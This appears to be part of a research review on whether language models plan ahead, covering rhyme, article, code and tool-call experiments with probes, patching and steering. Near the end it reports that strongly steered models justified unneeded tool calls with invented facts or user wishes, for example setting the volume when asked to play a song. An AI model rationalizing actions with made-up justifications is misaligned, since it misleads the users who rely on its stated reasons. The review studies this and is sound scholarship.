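In English agreement, a feature for the planned noun activates a feature for the right article. The Chinese circuits begin the same way, with a "bird" feature active before the model writes the measure word for birds. But features for particular measure words were often missing. Holding the later features fixed removed only about half of the effect, so part of the noun features' influence is direct. The researchers suggest that some measure words are close enough in meaning to their nouns for this direct influence to be enough.

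A model can represent an upcoming word without being able to prepare for it, as the Spanish results show. Hanna and Ameisen found only a few planning features in Spanish, and these respond to the target word in English. An English "octopus" feature carries no grammatical gender, so the model would need a further step to get from it to "el". They attribute the weak results mainly to the shortage of planning features, since Qwen-3 is not especially good at Spanish.

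The couplet circuit in the same models has different components. It includes features near the end of a line that trigger the search for a rhyme, and the account of the article circuit includes nothing comparable. When the researchers strongly suppressed these end-of-line features, rhyming accuracy fell below 20% in every model above 0.6B, on couplets the models had rhymed correctly before. They also identified the five heads in each model whose attention to the first line dropped most under suppression. Redirecting those heads away from the first line also lowered rhyming accuracy, but by less.

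These differences led Hanna and Ameisen to describe planning as piecemeal. They think a model may learn to plan for articles but not for couplets because articles affect its training loss more and it is too small to learn both.

The circuit comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers compared the circuits by inspection and report no experiment testing whether damaging the parts used for rhyming affects the choice of article. The tasks also place different demands on the model. In the article task, the noun features are active at the position where the model chooses the article, so no attention head has to carry the plan forward. In a couplet, the model has to carry the rhyme from one line to the next. The two circuits would therefore look different even if the model had a general mechanism for carrying plans over longer distances.

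The models' uneven abilities are better evidence for separate mechanisms. A general mechanism should be able to prepare for any target the model represents. The 14B model prepares for "accountant", but Hanna and Ameisen found no clear sign that it shapes the next line of a poem to fit the rhyme sound it represents at the end of the first line.

They also used planning features from the article task to steer models that were continuing children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The link from noun to article may work only in certain contexts, but a story also offers many other ways to introduce a noun, such as "the accountant" or "her accountant", so the absence of "a" or "an" doesn't show that the model failed to prepare for the word.

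### Verse and question answering in Gemma models

Maar and colleagues come closest to testing the same parts on two planning tasks. They wrote questions whose answers are nouns, and paired the nouns so that one takes "an" and the other takes "a", such as "elephant" and "whale". They then built steering vectors with the method they had used for verse and added these vectors near the end of the question. Two worked examples in the prompt showed the model that answers should include an article.

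In all 23 models, steering an "elephant" question toward "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common. It also made "whale" more common, but only to a fraction of its frequency on questions about whales. Maar and colleagues count the change of article as backward planning.

That conclusion is open to doubt because every pair used to build the vectors sets a noun that takes "an" against one that takes "a". The average difference between the two sets of questions may therefore include a signal for the article itself. Adding that difference could change the article even if the model has no plan for the noun, and the new article would then make a matching noun more likely.

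A follow-up on Gemma 3 27B partly answers this objection. It used questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The researchers steered at the question mark, away from the answer 3 and toward the answer 1. The number changed in about 9% of cases overall, but on the question about keys the model wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers wrote "is" into the answer without steering, the model never continued with "1", so the vector must have carried some information about the number as well as the verb. Steering in the other direction, from 1 toward 3, changed the verb in about half of cases and never changed the number, as would be expected if the vector encoded only the verb.

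Maar and colleagues compared attention heads across rhyming and question answering in Gemma 2 9B. The two heads that carry the steered rhyme contribute little when the model answers a question. Most of the processing for question answering happens in later layers, where a head in layer 39 seems particularly important. They conclude that the two tasks use "distinct circuits" of similar shape. Their abstract calls implicit planning "a universal mechanism", meaning that it occurs in all the models they tested, not that the tasks share a circuit.

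This result counts against the idea that a single set of heads carries every kind of plan, but the researchers give no figures for the heads in question answering, and the two tasks have different kinds of targets. In verse, the model aims at a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 2 9B toward either "night" or "light", they could shift the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points, much less than they could shift a whole rhyme family. Heads that specialize in carrying sounds would therefore play no role in answering a question about whales. The distance to the target also differs, because the article comes at the very start of the answer, while a rhyme comes at the end of a line.

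### A search for planned tokens in code

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test for planning that would work on any task and at any distance, so that they could compare verse with programming. They applied it to both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. A planning feature must promote a later token, which they call future-token encoding. Suppressing the feature must also remove that token and change the text leading up to it, which they call precursor influence. They check for future-token encoding by converting the direction a feature writes into a score for every token in the vocabulary and seeing whether the later token scores among the highest.

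Checking every feature at every position would be far too slow. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and the sparse autoencoders that the researchers used have about 16,000 features for each. For a text of 100 tokens, that comes to over 40 million combinations (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently dropping a zero). They narrow the search as follows:

1. For each token the model is about to write, they find a set of features large enough to recover at least 60% of the original prediction. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
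2. They keep those that promote a later token and group them by layer, position and target. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. They suppress each group as a whole and check for precursor influence, setting aside cases where the output turns to nonsense.
4. Within a group that passes, they work backward through the text to find the earliest position at which suppression still removes the target.
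5. They test the remaining features just before the target appears. Those that matter only there count as improvisation.

On the "grab it" couplet, the instruction-tuned model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no features met both criteria at any point in the line. The researchers examined the circuit by hand and found features for sounds such as "et" and features for compulsion, such as "had to" and "must". These seem to combine at the end of the line to produce "habit". The autoencoders covered only the outputs of MLP blocks, so the search could have missed a plan carried by attention heads. But Jacopin's patching experiment on the same model showed no sign of a plan at the line break.

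The programming tasks came from MBPP, a benchmark of 974 short Python problems with unit tests. Nainani and colleagues took the first 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave the other 36 neither label.

One of the 13 planning cases asks for a function that sorts a list of pairs by the second value in each. The model had written `return sorted(marks` and was about to continue with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second value. At the word "sorted", the researchers found a feature in the lowest layer that promotes "1". When they suppressed it, the model wrote a closing parenthesis instead of the comma, so the code sorted by the first value and failed its tests. The researchers infer that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1".

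In another case, the model had to compute the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. It normally writes `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. The researchers traced the "2" in this formula to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. When they suppressed that feature, the model wrote `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`, which is wrong. Their appendix lists the suppressed token as "1", probably by mistake, since the altered code still contains a 1.

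The tetrahedral case has a more serious problem. The instruction reads "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the criteria accepted a feature at "find" as a plan for the formula. Gemma processes text from left to right, so at "find" it has not yet read what it is supposed to find. That feature therefore cannot be a plan for this formula, and it would be equally active for any problem that opened with the same words. Features closer to the formula may still hold a plan.

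The sorting example is also less clear than it looks, because a feature in the lowest layer has had only one round of attention to collect information from earlier words. It may mostly reflect the word "sorted", which Python programmers often follow with this `key=lambda` expression. In that case the feature helps the model complete a familiar phrase, much like the short plans for "in the night" that Hanna and Ameisen found in verse.

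In the most convincing case, the model has to find the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits. It starts its solution with `digits.sort()`. The feature that promotes "sort" is in layer 17, at the tab just before this line, so the model has read the whole problem and done most of its processing by then. Suppressing the feature made the model skip the sorting and write a loop that returns the largest single digit. The plan is short, however, since only "digits" and a period come before "sort".

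### Ambiguous cases and the effect of instruction tuning

Nainani and colleagues use the label "can't say" when a feature meets the criteria but the result has another plausible explanation. In a problem about divisibility, suppressing features for "for" disrupted the model's code. But "for" already appeared in the prompt, so those features might only have reflected a word the model had read. In the digits problem, suppressing features for a minus sign produced pages of stray quotation marks, which suggests that the intervention damaged the model more than it removed a plan. The tetrahedral problem also has an ambiguous case one line before the formula, where suppression made the model repeat "the".

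Setting these cases aside is sensible, but it shows how much depends on the strength of the intervention. The researchers tried a range of strengths for each group of features. A strong enough intervention can change the next token and some later ones, and remove the target, without producing obvious nonsense. The researchers describe no control in which they suppressed unrelated features equally strongly and counted how often those passed the test. Without one, it is difficult to tell how many of the 13 planning labels are correct.

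Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with the base model. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. In the digits problem, its target was "max", and it never sorted the list. They conclude that the base model can already plan and that instruction tuning improves the choice of target. The planning problems may also be harder, which would lower the base model's score whether or not it planned.

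In all of these cases, the planned target is a token in the code, as the criteria require. A model could also plan the program's result, such as a list in descending order. It could produce that list by calling `sort`, calling `sorted` or writing a loop that repeatedly picks out the largest digit. If the model represented the order itself, it might still find another way to produce it when "sort" was suppressed. It didn't in the digits problem, possibly because it had no separate representation of the result or because suppressing "sort" also removed the idea of sorting.

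The tetrahedral problem has the same difficulty. With "2" suppressed, the model switched to calculating each number from the one before, which is a reasonable alternative. But the correct version of that calculation adds n(n+1)/2, which also contains a 2, so the intervention blocked both methods. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model was planning for the right answer or only for the formula.

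### Parts that models do share

Other work on circuits gives some reason to expect reuse. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium uses mostly the same attention heads for two tasks that seem unrelated. In the name task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and has to complete "Robert gave a ring to". Some heads detect that "Robert" is repeated, others suppress attention to that name, and "mover" heads copy the remaining name into the output. In the color task, a repeated word such as "pencil" identifies the object in question. Different heads then gather what the question asks for, and largely the same mover heads copy the color.

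The heads that suppress attention in the name task are also active in the color task, but they spread their effect over all the colors and slightly lower the model's performance. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the wrong colors, the mover heads paid less attention to those colors and accuracy rose from about 50% to 81.5%. A model can therefore have a part that would help with a task and not use it properly, so failure to plan in one task does not prove that the model lacks the parts needed for lookahead.

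Neither task involves lookahead, because the next word to write is already in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues also point out that GPT-2 Small's circuit for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with its circuit for the name task. Their findings suggest that models reuse heads when two tasks need the same operation. Retrieving a rhyme from the previous line is also a form of copying from the prompt, so the heads that do it may well serve other copying tasks.

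Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses some features across tasks. The same addition feature works in sums and in journal citations. Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features represent smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages, while separate features set the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language. A model can therefore apply one operation to many inputs, as a general lookahead mechanism would, but in these examples the model computes only what comes next.

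### One mechanism or several

The evidence so far favors separate mechanisms for different planning tasks, though these mechanisms follow a common pattern. The strongest evidence is that the two rhyme heads in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to question answering. The uneven abilities of Qwen-3 and the different circuits for English articles and Chinese measure words also support this view. Gemma-2-2B may be another example, since it showed signs of planning in code but not in verse, although problems with the code labels weaken this evidence.

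This evidence mostly rules out the strong version of the general hypothesis, in which one fixed circuit handles every plan. A weaker version could still be true, in which models share the parts that adjust earlier words to suit a target but use different parts to fetch each kind of target. Testing it would require tasks matched in distance and type of target, which none of these comparisons used. Measuring the overlap between circuits would not settle it either, because the result depends too much on the method used to find the circuits.

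These tasks most clearly share the representation of the target, which is usually the one the model also uses when reading. A model that can recognize an error message may therefore already have a feature it could use to anticipate one. But it would also need a connection from that feature to its choice of tool call, and the Spanish and couplet results suggest that models don't automatically get such connections once they can represent the target.

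## Probing studies of code and coding agents

In Nainani and colleagues' coding problems, every planned target was a token such as "sort" or "2". A program's behavior is more like a tool result than these tokens are, because a computer produces the behavior when the program runs.

Most of the evidence on whether models represent behavior comes from probes, which can succeed even if the model isn't planning. With code, a probe may predict whether a program will work in the future from whether it works now or from how hard the task is, since both affect the outcome.

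### Program states in a grid world

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of grids, which specified a program by showing the grid before and after it ran, followed by the program itself. The programs had six to ten operations, such as `move` and `turnRight`, and no loops or conditions. The text never showed a grid partway through a program, unlike the execution traces used to train some newer code models. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new specifications.

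The researchers recorded the model's activations as it wrote and ran each program one operation at a time. They then trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting point, and whether it faced an obstacle. The table gives the average accuracy over these three facts. "Current" means the state after the operation the model is about to write.

| Method | Current state | One operation later | Two operations later |
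|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The last row is a persistence baseline, which takes the true current state and predicts that it will stay the same. Only the two-layer network at two operations ahead beat it, by 1.7 percentage points. But the probe has to read the current state from the activations, while the baseline is given it. A probe that read that state with 82.3% accuracy and predicted no change would be right about 62% of the time (0.823 × 0.756), plus some cases where a misread state happened to match the later one. The network's 77.3% is well above that, so it probably also used information about operations still to come.

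That information may be fairly simple. The prompt shows the final grid, and near the end of a program the state two operations ahead is often the final state. The activations could therefore contain the robot's destination, taken from the prompt, but not the path to it.

Jin and Rinard were more concerned that the activations might contain only a list of the operations so far, and that a probe trained on thousands of examples could learn to execute that list itself. To test this, they changed what the operations mean. In one version, `turnRight` turns the robot left and `turnLeft` turns it right. In a more extreme version, all five operations change meaning; for example, `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left. They ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. If the activations held only a list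 of operations, a probe should learn the new rules as easily as the old ones.

Accuracy fell under both sets of altered rules. For the one-layer network, accuracy on the current state fell from 79.1% to 76.7% when left and right were swapped, and to 66.7% under the harsher rules. At two operations ahead, it fell from 72.5% to 69.1% and 59.1%. A small drop for the left-right swap is expected if the model represents the real states, because a probe can convert a path into its mirror image fairly easily. The harsher rules may produce states that are harder to predict regardless of what the model represents, which may explain part of the larger drop. But the timing during training supports the researchers' interpretation. The gap between the real rules and the left-right swap was close to zero early on and grew as the model became better at writing correct programs.

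Under the harsher rules, the two-layer probe's score on the current state dropped 6.2 points, compared with 12.4 for the one-layer probe. More powerful probes can do more of the interpretation themselves, which matters because only the two-layer probe beat the persistence baseline. Jin and Rinard call their control an intervention, but it changes the rules of the programming language, not the model. It is good evidence that the model represents program states, but it can't establish that the model uses them to choose operations.

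### Following a value through a program

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) provide causal evidence for a simpler kind of program. They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters on programs of 17 lines. Each line but the last sets a variable to a digit or to the value of another variable, and the last line contains the variable whose value the model must give. If a program contains `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, the value of `z` is 8. The chain of assignments that leads to the answer can have up to four links, and the lines outside it are distractors. The trained model answered over 99.9% of new programs correctly.

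To follow the value through the network, the researchers copied each program and changed only the starting digit. They then patched activations from the copy into the original run, one layer and token at a time, and checked whether the model gave the new digit. In most programs, the value traveled along the chain. It passed from the "8" to the "b" in `q = b`, then to the "q" in `z = q`, and finally to the question.

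Patching individual attention heads showed which ones moved the value. Head 5 in layer 6 handled most of the first link, and head 7 in layer 7 contributed less. Head 2 in layer 7, head 3 in layer 8 and head 4 in layer 9 handled the next two links, and three heads in layer 11 moved the value to the answer. Head 3 in layer 8 contributed to both the second and third links, so the model reuses at least one head for the same operation at different points in a chain. In chains of four links, patching traced the value only partway, although the model still answered correctly, so this explanation is incomplete for the longest chains.

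Early in training, the model also learned a shortcut of answering with the digit on the first line, which helped raise its accuracy from 12% to 56%. The finished model still uses this shortcut when the answer is on the first line, sending the digit straight to the end of the program after one layer. A network can therefore have both a general method and a shortcut for the same task, and a patching experiment may find either one, depending on the examples.

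This model works out what a program will produce without running it, as an agent would have to do to anticipate a tool result. But the prompt already contains the whole program, so the heads can copy a value along existing links. To plan toward a result, a model has to work backward from a desired value to the lines that would produce it. The Karel model must do something like this to write correct programs, but Jin and Rinard did not trace how.

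### Coding agents and their future edits

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project in steps, writing reasoning and a tool call at each step. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) tested whether these agents' activations contain information about programs the agents have not yet written.

The study used 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, two benchmarks whose tasks require changes to real projects. The agents used either Laguna-XS.2 or Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, both open models, and made up to ten attempts at each task. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits, since agents spend most of their steps reading files and running tests.

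After each edit, the researchers checked the program for the four properties in the table below. They labeled every token the agent wrote according to the latest edit, treating the original program as an edit made before the run began. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream at five layers, keeping all attempts at a task together in either the training or the test data.

The table shows the probes' AUC for the current program at the best layer. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0.

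| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen3.6, Verified | Qwen3.6, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

AUC fell to about 0.50 when the labels were shuffled. For the three properties that depend on running tests, the probes did best in the middle layers. The results for compiling are harder to interpret. On Verified, over 92% of programs parse, so there is little to predict. On Pro, a probe on Laguna's first layer already scored 0.76, before the model had done much processing. Pro includes projects in several programming languages, so the probe may mainly be detecting the language.

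Probes for the current program also worked on the benchmark they had not been trained on, so the signal is not specific to one set of tasks. In predicting whether the program passes the tests, they had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 with Qwen3.6 and 0.65 to 0.67 with Laguna.

To test for lookahead, Silva and colleagues trained a separate probe for each distance from 0 to 50 steps to predict the label that applied that many steps later. They left out the last 50 steps of each run so that every distance used the same tokens. This also excluded all runs shorter than 50 steps. These are the approximate results for probes predicting whether Laguna passes the tests.

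| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The curves drop steeply over the first 25 steps and then level off slightly above chance. The researchers conclude that agents have a "latent programming horizon" of roughly 25 steps. They add that their probes do not show that the agent uses this information, and leave steering experiments to future work.

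### Persistence and difficulty

How far ahead a probe can predict may have little to do with lookahead, because the label often stays the same over those steps. Suppose an agent's program fails its tests at step 20 and the agent doesn't edit it again until step 40. A probe at step 20 can correctly predict that the program will fail at step 35 just by detecting that it fails now.

With so few edits, this must happen often. If two edits fell at random among 52 steps, a window of 10 steps would contain neither about 65% of the time, and a window of 25 steps about 27% of the time. Real edits don't fall at random, and the long runs in the lookahead test may contain more of them, but the pattern should be similar. AUC would start high and fall with distance, because an edit in between would become more likely. Silva and colleagues found a curve of this shape.

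Even the result for the current program may partly come from probes detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet, which is plain from the text the model has already read. Before the first edit, the program can't fail fewer tests than at the start or break a test that used to pass. It also fails the benchmark's tests, because each task asks for a change that those tests check. A probe that detected only whether an edit had been made could therefore score above chance on three of the four properties. This could also explain why Laguna's AUC for the current program on Pro was 0.82 in the lookahead test but 0.73 overall. The lookahead test leaves out the last 50 steps, which keeps the early part of long runs, where more tokens come before any edit.

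Task difficulty explains the plateau at 50 steps better than persistence does, since most runs will have changed by then. If a model tends to fail at a kind of task, the label will usually be negative at every distance. Splitting the data by task stops a probe from memorizing individual tasks, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at a programming problem would pass. The probe used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style tasks, it reached an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a classifier that used only prompt length. After he removed the part of the activations that prompt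 length could linearly predict, the probe still scored 0.842.

Prompt length is only a rough measure of difficulty, though. The benchmark also labels its problems easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco did not test how much of the signal remains within one of these levels. He also used a single attempt per problem, so the data cannot show whether the probe detects hard problems or predicts whether a particular attempt will fail. And because he limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, some failures may be long solutions that were cut off, in which case the probe could do well by recognizing problems that need a lot of code.

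In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) provide more direct evidence for the role of difficulty. They trained predictors of program correctness on either LiveCodeBench or BigCodeBench, whose practical tasks call software libraries, and tested them on the other benchmark. The predictors transferred fairly well, but largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem. The transfer that Silva and colleagues report could therefore come from a probe that mostly detects hard tasks.

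The paper's appendix does not resolve the issue. It repeats the lookahead analysis for distances of up to 15 steps on nearly all the runs, which shows that excluding short runs did not cause the curve. Shuffling the labels doesn't resolve it either, because this breaks the labels' connection to the current program and to difficulty as well as to any plan. The paper has no persistence baseline like the one Jin and Rinard used.

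A better test would use only tokens at which the program currently fails and the agent makes exactly one more edit within the chosen distance. The probe would then have to distinguish edits that fix the program from edits that don't, and information about the program's current state would not help. Comparing only attempts at the same task would remove the effect of task difficulty. The data allow this, since they include up to ten attempts per task and 14,090 runs with at least two edits. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to finished programs by building pairs that differ only in the fault that makes one of them wrong.

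The test would also need a text-only baseline, such as a classifier given the transcript up to that point, because the probe may be picking up a plan the agent has already written. If the baseline did equally well, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence of hidden lookahead. A probe that passed all these checks would show that the model has information about the outcome of a future edit. The probe could still be detecting general confusion in the model rather than a representation of what the program will do.

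### Interventions on code representations

A few studies have gone beyond prediction and changed the activations. Campos and colleagues asked a model whether a finished program was correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. They searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that controls this answer. They trained the directions on pairs of programs that the model had judged correctly, so that copying the activations along these directions from one program's run into the other's would also transfer the answer.

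In Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe restricted to these directions best predicted when the model's verdict could be trusted on programs in a language that the probe had not trained on. It beat the best method that used no interventions by 0.04 AUC on average. The advantage did not hold consistently in gpt-oss-20b or when the benchmark changed. The search also targeted the model's verdict on a program it had already read. That verdict may be wrong, and the model does not necessarily form one while writing code.

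Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that are present before the model writes anything and predict whether its code will be correct. They gave the base version of Gemma-2-2B problems from MBPP, which Nainani and colleagues also used, and examined sparse-autoencoder features at the last token of the prompt. They report that one feature predicts incorrect code with an F1 of 0.821.

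That score is less impressive than it sounds because the model solves only 29.9% of the problems. A rule that always predicts failure would have a precision of about 0.70 and an F1 of about 0.82. The feature had a precision of 0.703 and flagged 98.5% of the incorrect programs. Its AUC of about 0.6 better reflects how poorly it distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones.

The causal tests used other features, chosen because they were active much more often before correct code than before incorrect code, or the reverse. Adding the best feature for correct code fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Given the model's success rate, that is about three programs fixed and four broken per hundred problems. The researchers also altered the model's weights so it could no longer write this feature's direction into the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of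 the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature.

The feature clearly has a causal effect, but the effect is probably not specific to correctness. Without the feature, the model wrote comments or nothing where it had written working code. The feature mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comments. It may be part of how the model starts or lays out code, which the model has to do to write any correct program.

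Tahimic and Cheng's prompts included test cases that give the program's expected output, such as `min_cost(...) == 8`. Adding the feature raised the share of attention that the last prompt token gave to these tests by 14.6 percentage points. They conclude that writing correct code depends on attending to the tests. However, they showed only that attention shifted along with a small number of successful corrections, and they did not block that attention to see whether the corrections disappeared. This observation is more relevant to planning for results because, if they are right, the desired result would be available to the model as text in the prompt, much as a rhyme word is in the previous line.

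Other work also finds that correctness is easier to detect than to control. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Probes could separate passing from failing code, but not consistently better than the model's own confidence could. Steering along the probe's direction did not reliably improve the code, and steering the opposite way made it worse. As with other strong interventions, this damage is weak evidence that the direction represents correctness. Silva and colleagues also cite *CodeCircuit* (2026), which predicts correctness from attribution graphs, the kind of traced circuit that Lindsey and colleagues use, instead of a linear probe. That result is still a correlation unless someone also intervenes on the circuit.

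*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful comparison of reading and control. It uses eleven roles that a variable can have in a program. For example, a "gatherer" accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far. Programmers can write either role in many ways, so the roles describe behavior more than text.

Across five models, probes identified variables' roles with an average precision of 0.90 (chance is 0.50) and did better than classifiers given only the variable's name or the preceding code. When an edit removed a variable's role, the probes scored the original version above the edited one in 81% to 88% of pairs. But at their usual threshold, they still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. The probes also read from a point after the relevant operation, so these results concern code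 the model has already processed.

Vasson and colleagues then removed role features from three Gemma models while the models solved MBPP problems. In Gemma 3 12B, the role disappeared from the program in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those 131 programs passed their tests. In 13 of those 15 cases, the model had also passed without the intervention. The corresponding numbers for the two smaller models were 3 of 109 and 0 of 91. The share of programs that lost the role and passed was not clearly higher than when the researchers removed random features.

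Experiments on planned behavior should look for results like those 13 cases. The model lost one way of writing the program and wrote another that passed the same tests, as might happen if it were planning for the result rather than for particular code. Nainani and colleagues saw no such recovery when they suppressed "sort". But random features did about as well, so the successes may only mean that these problems have several easy solutions. No one has yet found a representation of the intended result that would explain them.

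## Probing and steering studies of tool calls

The line between what the model writes and what it doesn't is clearer in a tool call than in a program. In 2026, several research groups read or changed a model's activations shortly before a call. They found signals for whether the model will call a tool, whether it needs one and which one it will choose. These signals all concern the call, and none of the experiments shows that the model anticipated what the call would return.

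### Deciding to call before reasoning

A model that reasons in writing could choose its action before or during the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think*, using two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. In the first, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. They built the second from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) by mixing requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that no listed tool fits.

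The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call a tool. Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probes had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Performance was lower about 5% of the way through the reasoning and nearly perfect by the end. Predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at the end more than 80% of the time.

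A probe can score this well even if the model has not yet decided anything. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and in the BFCL mixture the model should call a tool exactly when a listed one fits. The probe may therefore be detecting whether the prompt lists a suitable tool.

To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector from the average difference in pre-reasoning activations between examples where the model called a tool and examples where it didn't. The table shows how often adding or subtracting a large multiple of this vector reversed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 held-out examples.

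| Model and benchmark | Multiple of the vector | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 12 | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 12 | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 12 | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 30 | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from the unrelated task of separating true from false answers. It reversed none of the decisions, so the effect does not come from steering the model in just any direction.

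However, these figures come from adding 12 or 30 times the vector, while adding it once would be enough to move the average "no call" state to the average "call" state. At four times the vector, steering reversed only 6% to 16% of Qwen3-4B's decisions. The activations behind the table's results are probably unlike any that the models reach without steering.

The timing of the intervention is a bigger problem for the claim that the models decide early. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from the state before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model read the prompt and wrote its reasoning and response, so it may have had its effect at the very end. Steering every token of a line of verse would have the same weakness, because the rhyme could change at the last moment. Qwen3-4B also reversed its decision more often with reasoning on (26% to 62%) than off (18% to 29%),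 perhaps because the vector then acted on hundreds of extra tokens.

Steering also changed the model's reasoning, and this effect is more informative. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song played, that the available function was `set_volume`, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100.

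Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered responses into six categories. They agreed on the category for 161 of the responses in which steering induced a call. In 108 of these, the response justified the call with invented facts or user wishes, and in 48 it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak argument. When steering suppressed a call, responses more often contained long hesitation or wavering. Both models were given information about which response was steered and in which direction, which could have influenced their choices.

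This rationalizing resembles a line of verse that changes to reach a new rhyme, since the text before the altered tool call now leads up to it. Under strong steering, the text can evidently lead to a call that doesn't produce a useful result, since setting the volume won't play the song. This doesn't show that the model ignores results when it decides without steering.

### A tool-call vector in Qwen3-8B

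*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* traces the decision through the layers of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. In this mode, the first token of the response shows whether the model is calling a tool, because every call opens with a special marker. The researchers used 500 pairs of coding prompts, 300 for analysis and 200 for testing. The prompts in each pair were identical except for one verb, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the model called a tool with one verb, such as "write", and answered in text with the other, such as "discuss".

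Patching, transcoders and measurements of what each component writes gave the following account:

1. In the early layers, the information that matters is at the verb. It then moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its first output token.
2. Layers 20 to 23 produce most of the difference between "call" and "no call" at that last token. MLP blocks contribute 77.7% of it and attention heads the rest.
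3. At layer 24, copying the last token's state from a "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt makes the model call a tool in every test pair.
4. In layers 25 to 35, three attention heads that look at the instructions for formatting a call, together with features in the MLP blocks, turn this state into the opening marker.

The tool-call vector is the average difference between the two states at layer 24. Adding it to the "discuss" prompts made the model call a tool in every case, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts stopped every call. The intervention is much smaller than in the previous experiment and affects only one token at one layer.

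The vector also worked outside coding. The researchers kept its direction, adjusted its length and applied it to web searches, database queries and emails. It induced and suppressed calls in all the test pairs, while a random vector of the same length changed none. In longer customer-service conversations, with 16 to 43 tools available, adding the original vector induced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. Subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of calls. Random vectors changed at most 1.5% of these decisions.

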